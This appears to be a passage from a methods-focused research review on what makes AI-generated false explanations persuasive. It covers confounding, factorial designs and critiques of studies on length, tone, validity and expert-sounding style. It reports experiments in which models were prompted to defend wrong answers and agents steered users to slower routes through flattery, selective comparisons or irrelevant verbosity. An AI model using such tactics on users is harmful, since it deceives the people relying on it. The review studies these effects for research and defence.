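To test this account directly, researchers could give doctors wrong answers from inside and outside their specialty, each with a plain and a technical explanation. If expertise itself makes people ignore jargon, the technical explanation would be barely more convincing than the plain one in either case. If doctors resist jargon only when they can check the content, its advantage would be larger outside their specialty.

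## Comparing features when they occur together

Suppose a language model defends the same wrong answer twice, the second time after being told to be more convincing. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary defense | More convincing defense |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 60 | 120 |
| Separate claims | 3 | 8 |
| Hedges | 2 | 0 |
| Readers who accept the answer | 50% | 60% |

The extra ten percentage points could come from the additional words, the additional claims, the missing hedges or some mixture. The data perfectly fit an effect of a sixth of a point per extra word, but they fit an effect of two points per extra claim just as well. If only the claims matter, adding 60 words that make no new claims would have no effect.

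When features occur together, their effects are hard to separate, a problem statisticians call confounding. It is hard to avoid when a model writes the texts, because telling the model to change one feature usually changes others. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Pauli and colleagues in which asking models for different persuasive styles substantially changed the length of their answers. Limiting the length, however, can make the text less persuasive.

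A regression can separate two features only to the extent that they vary independently. If their correlation across the texts is r, the standard error of each feature's estimated effect grows by a factor of

1 ÷ √(1 − r²)

When length and number of claims have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their estimated effects are 2.3 times as large as with no correlation. It would take about five times as many texts to get the same precision as with no correlation.

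### Designs that separate features

A factorial experiment uses every combination of the features. With two lengths and two tones, each wrong answer needs four versions. Each length then appears equally often with each tone, so an effect of tone can't be mistaken for an effect of length. Steyvers and colleagues used this design for length and stated confidence. The design can also show whether one feature changes the effect of another, for example whether a confident tone helps an invalid argument more than a valid one. Each added feature with two levels doubles the number of versions, so five such features require 32 versions of every answer.

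A study that compares features in combination may need to include the reader's expertise as a factor. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that technical terms might convince a layperson while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning behind them. Averaging the results over both kinds of reader would hide this difference.

In a minimal edit, the researcher changes one thing in a text and leaves the rest alone. For example, one false argument is that the Empire State Building has only 44 elevators, so it doesn't have more than 70. Changing "only 44" to "at least 44" makes the argument invalid, because a building with at least 44 elevators could have 73. The subject, tone and number stay the same, and the text grows by one word. Length is harder to edit this way because extra words nearly always add content.

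Matching takes less work. The researcher picks different texts that are similar on average in everything except the feature of interest. But researchers can match texts only on features that someone has measured. Danry and colleagues, for example, don't report whether their valid and invalid texts were similar in length and reading level.

### More readers can't replace more texts

Researchers usually want to know about false explanations in general, not only the ones in their experiment. The texts are therefore a sample, just as the participants are. A mixed model allows for both by splitting each rating into parts:

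rating = overall average + effect of the feature + this reader's tendency + this text's tendency + noise

Suppose an experiment has 28 false headlines, 14 with a valid defense and 14 with an invalid one. Some headlines are more believable than others, so the average ratings of the texts would differ even if all the arguments were equally good. Assume that these averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and that individual ratings of one text have a standard deviation of 1 point. Ignoring differences between readers, the standard error of the difference between valid and invalid texts is

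√[(0.4² + 1² ÷ ratings per text) × (1 ÷ valid texts + 1 ÷ invalid texts)]

| Texts | Ratings per text | Total ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 100 | 2,800 | 0.156 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 28,000 | 0.152 |
| 28 | 10,000 | 280,000 | 0.151 |
| 280 | 10 | 2,800 | 0.061 |

Spreading the original 2,800 ratings over 280 texts instead of 28 reduces the standard error by more than half, while collecting a hundred times as many ratings of the same 28 texts reduces it by only 3%.

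The result for false headlines in the experiment by Danry and colleagues comes from four valid and seven invalid deceptive texts. Under the same assumptions, the standard error would be 0.25 points even with unlimited readers, more than the 0.23-point difference they found. If the headlines varied half as much, the standard error would be about 0.13 points. The conclusion therefore depends on how much the headlines varied, which is hard to estimate from 11 texts.

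If every headline had both a valid and an invalid defense, its plausibility would affect both ratings equally and cancel out. The remaining uncertainty would come from noise and from variation in the effect of validity between headlines. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, 2,800 ratings of 28 such pairs would give a standard error of 0.053, about a third of the standard error for unpaired texts.

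### Explanations that sound like an expert

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) varied four features of explanations at once. They recruited 205 people at an American university and online. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation by Meta's Llama 3.3, and rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong.

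| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Step by step, what-if, key factors, analogy or example, stated uncertainty, reframing, plain |
| Evidence | Citations and statistics, equations or proofs, a general reference to what the model has learned |
| Tone | Neutral, flattering, sympathetic |
| Layout | Plain text, visual emphasis |

These features can be combined in 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 126 ways. One explanation supported the wrong answer that food stays out of the larynx because the epiglottis moves upward, when it actually folds down. It included sympathy for readers who find biology overwhelming, a comparison of the epiglottis to a "smart lid", a citation of a physiology textbook, and emojis.

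Fan and colleagues ranked combinations of features by how much more people trusted wrong answers than right ones. The top combination, with a gap of 0.91 points, was step-by-step reasoning, citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. The second, with a gap of 0.86, was reframing, citations or statistics, a neutral tone and plain text. They conclude that false explanations persuade best when they resemble expert communication.

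The ranking is weak support for that conclusion. A neutral tone appears in six of the ten most persuasive combinations, but also in six of the ten least persuasive ones. Equations or proofs appear in five of the top ten and in all of the bottom ten. Fan and colleagues used equations or proofs as evidence only for mathematics and logic questions, so few people rated each combination that included them. If they used the three kinds of evidence equally often on those questions, each such combination received about seven ratings for wrong answers and one for right answers. Averages of so few ratings tend to be extreme by chance.

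If the researchers spread the ratings evenly, even the combinations with citations each had only about 64 ratings for wrong answers and 22 for right ones. The standard error of each gap would then be about 0.4 points. With that much noise, the highest gap among the more than 80 such combinations would probably be around 0.7 even if all were equally persuasive.

Averages for a single feature are more reliable than results for a single combination because they pool many combinations. In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations with citations or statistics more than those that referred generally to patterns the model had learned from its data. Such general references give hardly any reason to believe the answer, so part of the difference may come from giving any relevant reason at all. In most subjects, people trusted neutral explanations more than flattering or sympathetic ones.

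The experiment didn't vary logical validity. The researchers also removed the explanations that an AI judge had rated lowest for trustworthiness, so participants probably never saw the most obviously bad arguments.

### Near-equal trust in right and wrong answers

Fan and colleagues report that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59, but these averages cover only the ratings that people attributed to the explanation, about 65% of the total. Across all ratings, the averages work out to 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.81 for right ones. The gap was much larger among ratings that people attributed to their own knowledge, which averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

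People chose the reason for their rating after reading the explanation. Someone who noticed an error may have attributed their rating to their own knowledge, which would exclude that rating from the comparison of explanation-based ratings. The near-equal averages therefore partly reflect which ratings remained in the comparison.

The gap depended on how difficult GPT-4o judged the questions to be. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98). On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more (4.73 against 4.53). This fits the idea that people can resist a false explanation only when they can check the answer. But right and wrong answers came from different mixes of subjects. About 28% of the ratings in medicine and business were for right answers, compared with 16% in mathematics and in social science and law. Differences between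 the questions could therefore explain part of the pattern.

### Open persuasion adds little

False explanations should be less convincing when they sound like a sales pitch if sounding like an expert helps them. Marusich and colleagues tested explanations of varying persuasiveness on 320 people. GPT-4o predicted from a short table of facts whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a class, and was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Participants saw the same facts and GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, and then made their own prediction.

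Only the neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI, compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase for the somewhat persuasive explanations was borderline significant. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as the explanations became more persuasive. People's predictions were about equally accurate in all four conditions.

Explanations seem to have increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, though Marusich and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. About 30% of participants predicted more accurately than the AI when they saw no explanation or a neutral one, compared with 23% when they saw a persuasive one. This difference could easily be due to chance.

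The explanations had similar average lengths and reading levels, so these are unlikely to account for the results. But the extremely persuasive explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language. If their arguments were stronger but their style put people off, the two effects could have cancelled out, and this confounding would have hidden them both.

Participants also learned the right answer after each case, so they could discover that a forceful explanation might be wrong.

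Flattery did poorly in another experiment too. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose a driving route on a map that showed the time each route took. An AI agent then recommended a different route, usually a longer one, and people could change their choice. They did so 18% of the time when the agent praised their "discerning taste" and 10.7% of the time when it ranked the routes in a table without an explicit explanation.

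Openly persuasive language may still work in conversation, where extreme words such as "absolutely" seem to explain a small part of Claude's advantage over human persuaders.

### Long-winded and selective explanations

Masters and colleagues based their agents on research showing that people tend to prefer explanations that select a few causes, compare one option with another and sound conversational, and that people care little about probabilities. An agent can satisfy all of these preferences and still mislead.

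Two agents each changed people's choices over 43% of the time, much more often than the flattering one. One discussed factors such as directness, terrain and the timing of traffic lights at length. Everything it wrote was true, but none of it showed that the recommended route was better. The other compared its route only with slower ones and left out the faster ones. An agent that explained general formulas for distance and speed succeeded only 15% of the time.

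At the end, people could choose an agent to install in their car. Forty percent picked the long-winded one, 38% picked the one with selective comparisons, and 12% wanted none.

The travel times were on the screen, and neither of the successful agents gave reasons that established its recommendation. Invalid arguments can therefore be persuasive even when the information needed to reject them is visible. But no agent gave a valid argument for a slow route, so the experiment can't show whether validity would have made an argument more persuasive.

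Length may explain the long-winded agent's success, but its text also mentioned more considerations and probably seemed more thorough. The statistical agent's technical formulas were as uninformative about the particular route as the long-winded agent's text, but they changed few minds, so technical content alone doesn't seem to have been enough. People could also choose a route without believing a false fact, and some may have been happy to drive a few extra minutes.

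Selective comparison is common when models defend wrong answers. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues had three models defend the second-best answer to each of 500 everyday questions. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 had to defend "trouble", when the accepted answer was presumably "control". According to an AI classifier, 79% to 90% of the explanations presented the wrong answer as better than the alternatives, about 70% used facts or evidence selectively, and only 3% to 5% appealed to an authority.

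These percentages measure how often models used a strategy, not how well it worked. Ajwani and colleagues asked the models for a firm defense that also dismissed the other options, which explains why comparisons and confident wording were so common. They expect the same strategies to appear in explanations of right answers. When nearly every text uses a strategy, too few texts lack it for a useful comparison.

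Human raters scored each wrong answer 1, 3 or 5 for how convincing it was, before and after reading the explanation. The table lists their average ratings and the share of explanations in which the classifier found a logical fallacy.

| Model | Before | After | Rise | Explanations with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 0.57 | 11% |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 0.06 | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | 0.10 | 10% |

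Comparing the models doesn't clearly show whether logic matters. GPT-4's explanations raised the ratings most, and Claude's, which had the most fallacies, raised them least. But GPT-3.5's explanations had as few fallacies as GPT-4's and raised the ratings only slightly more than Claude's.

Differences in the starting ratings also make the models hard to compare. Raters gave these ratings before reading any explanation, and the wrong answers were the same for all three models, so the averages should have been close. Instead, they differed by almost 0.8 points, more than any explanation added. The raters who judged GPT-4's explanations were apparently stricter from the start, which left their ratings more room to rise.

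### Does logical validity outweigh peripheral cues?

Nobody has directly compared the effect of logical validity on belief in a false AI answer with the effect of length, tone or vocabulary. Danry and colleagues came closest by measuring validity, word count and reading ease in the same experiment. Only validity was significantly related to belief in false headlines, but this alone does not show that validity matters more than the other two.

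The researchers analyzed validity in one regression and word count and reading ease in another. If the valid texts were also longer or easier to read, those features could explain part of the apparent effect of validity. Also, if one effect is significant and another isn't, that doesn't show that the two effects differ.

The size of the effect of word count is uncertain as well. The preprint's text gives its coefficient on false headlines as 0.0008 points per word, while its table gives 0.01. Both versions can't be right, and they lead to different conclusions about a text with 20 extra words:

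- With a coefficient of 0.0008, the extra words would raise belief by about 0.02 points, far less than the 0.23 points associated with validity.
- With a coefficient of 0.01, they would raise it by about 0.2 points, nearly as much as validity.

If the coefficient is 0.01, the p-value of 0.61 implies a standard error of about 0.02 per word, so 20 words could plausibly have a much larger effect than validity, in either direction. The text also gives 0.0008 as the coefficient for reading ease, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

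Two experiments that did not involve AI explanations varied both the quality of an argument and a surface feature. In the experiment by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, quality mattered more than length or irrelevant neuroscience. In the experiment by Wood and colleagues, quality mattered more than length to knowledgeable students. Neither experiment tested the effect of logical validity, because a circular argument is valid and a weak argument may be just as valid as a strong one.

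Whether validity outweighs a cue also depends on how much of the cue the text contains. For example, a gap in the logic might matter more than an extra sentence but less than an extra page. A useful study would therefore compare the effect of a typical logical flaw with the effects of the range of lengths and tones that chatbots produce.

A direct test would use four defenses of each false claim: valid and plain, valid and polished, invalid and plain, and invalid and polished. The polished versions would be longer, more confident and more technical. If people believed the claim more after reading the polished invalid defense than after reading the plain valid one, those three features together would have outweighed validity. Researchers could then run a larger factorial experiment to find out which feature was responsible.

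Such a test is feasible. Forty false claims would yield 160 texts, and 400 people who each judged 20 different claims would provide 50 ratings per text. Under the assumptions used for the pairs of headlines, the standard error for comparing any two kinds of defense would be about 0.045 points. The test would also need to include true claims with honest explanations, because participants might otherwise learn to reject everything. Minimal edits, such as changing "only 44" to "at least 44", would keep the invalid defenses on topic, whereas some of GPT-3's texts were off topic.
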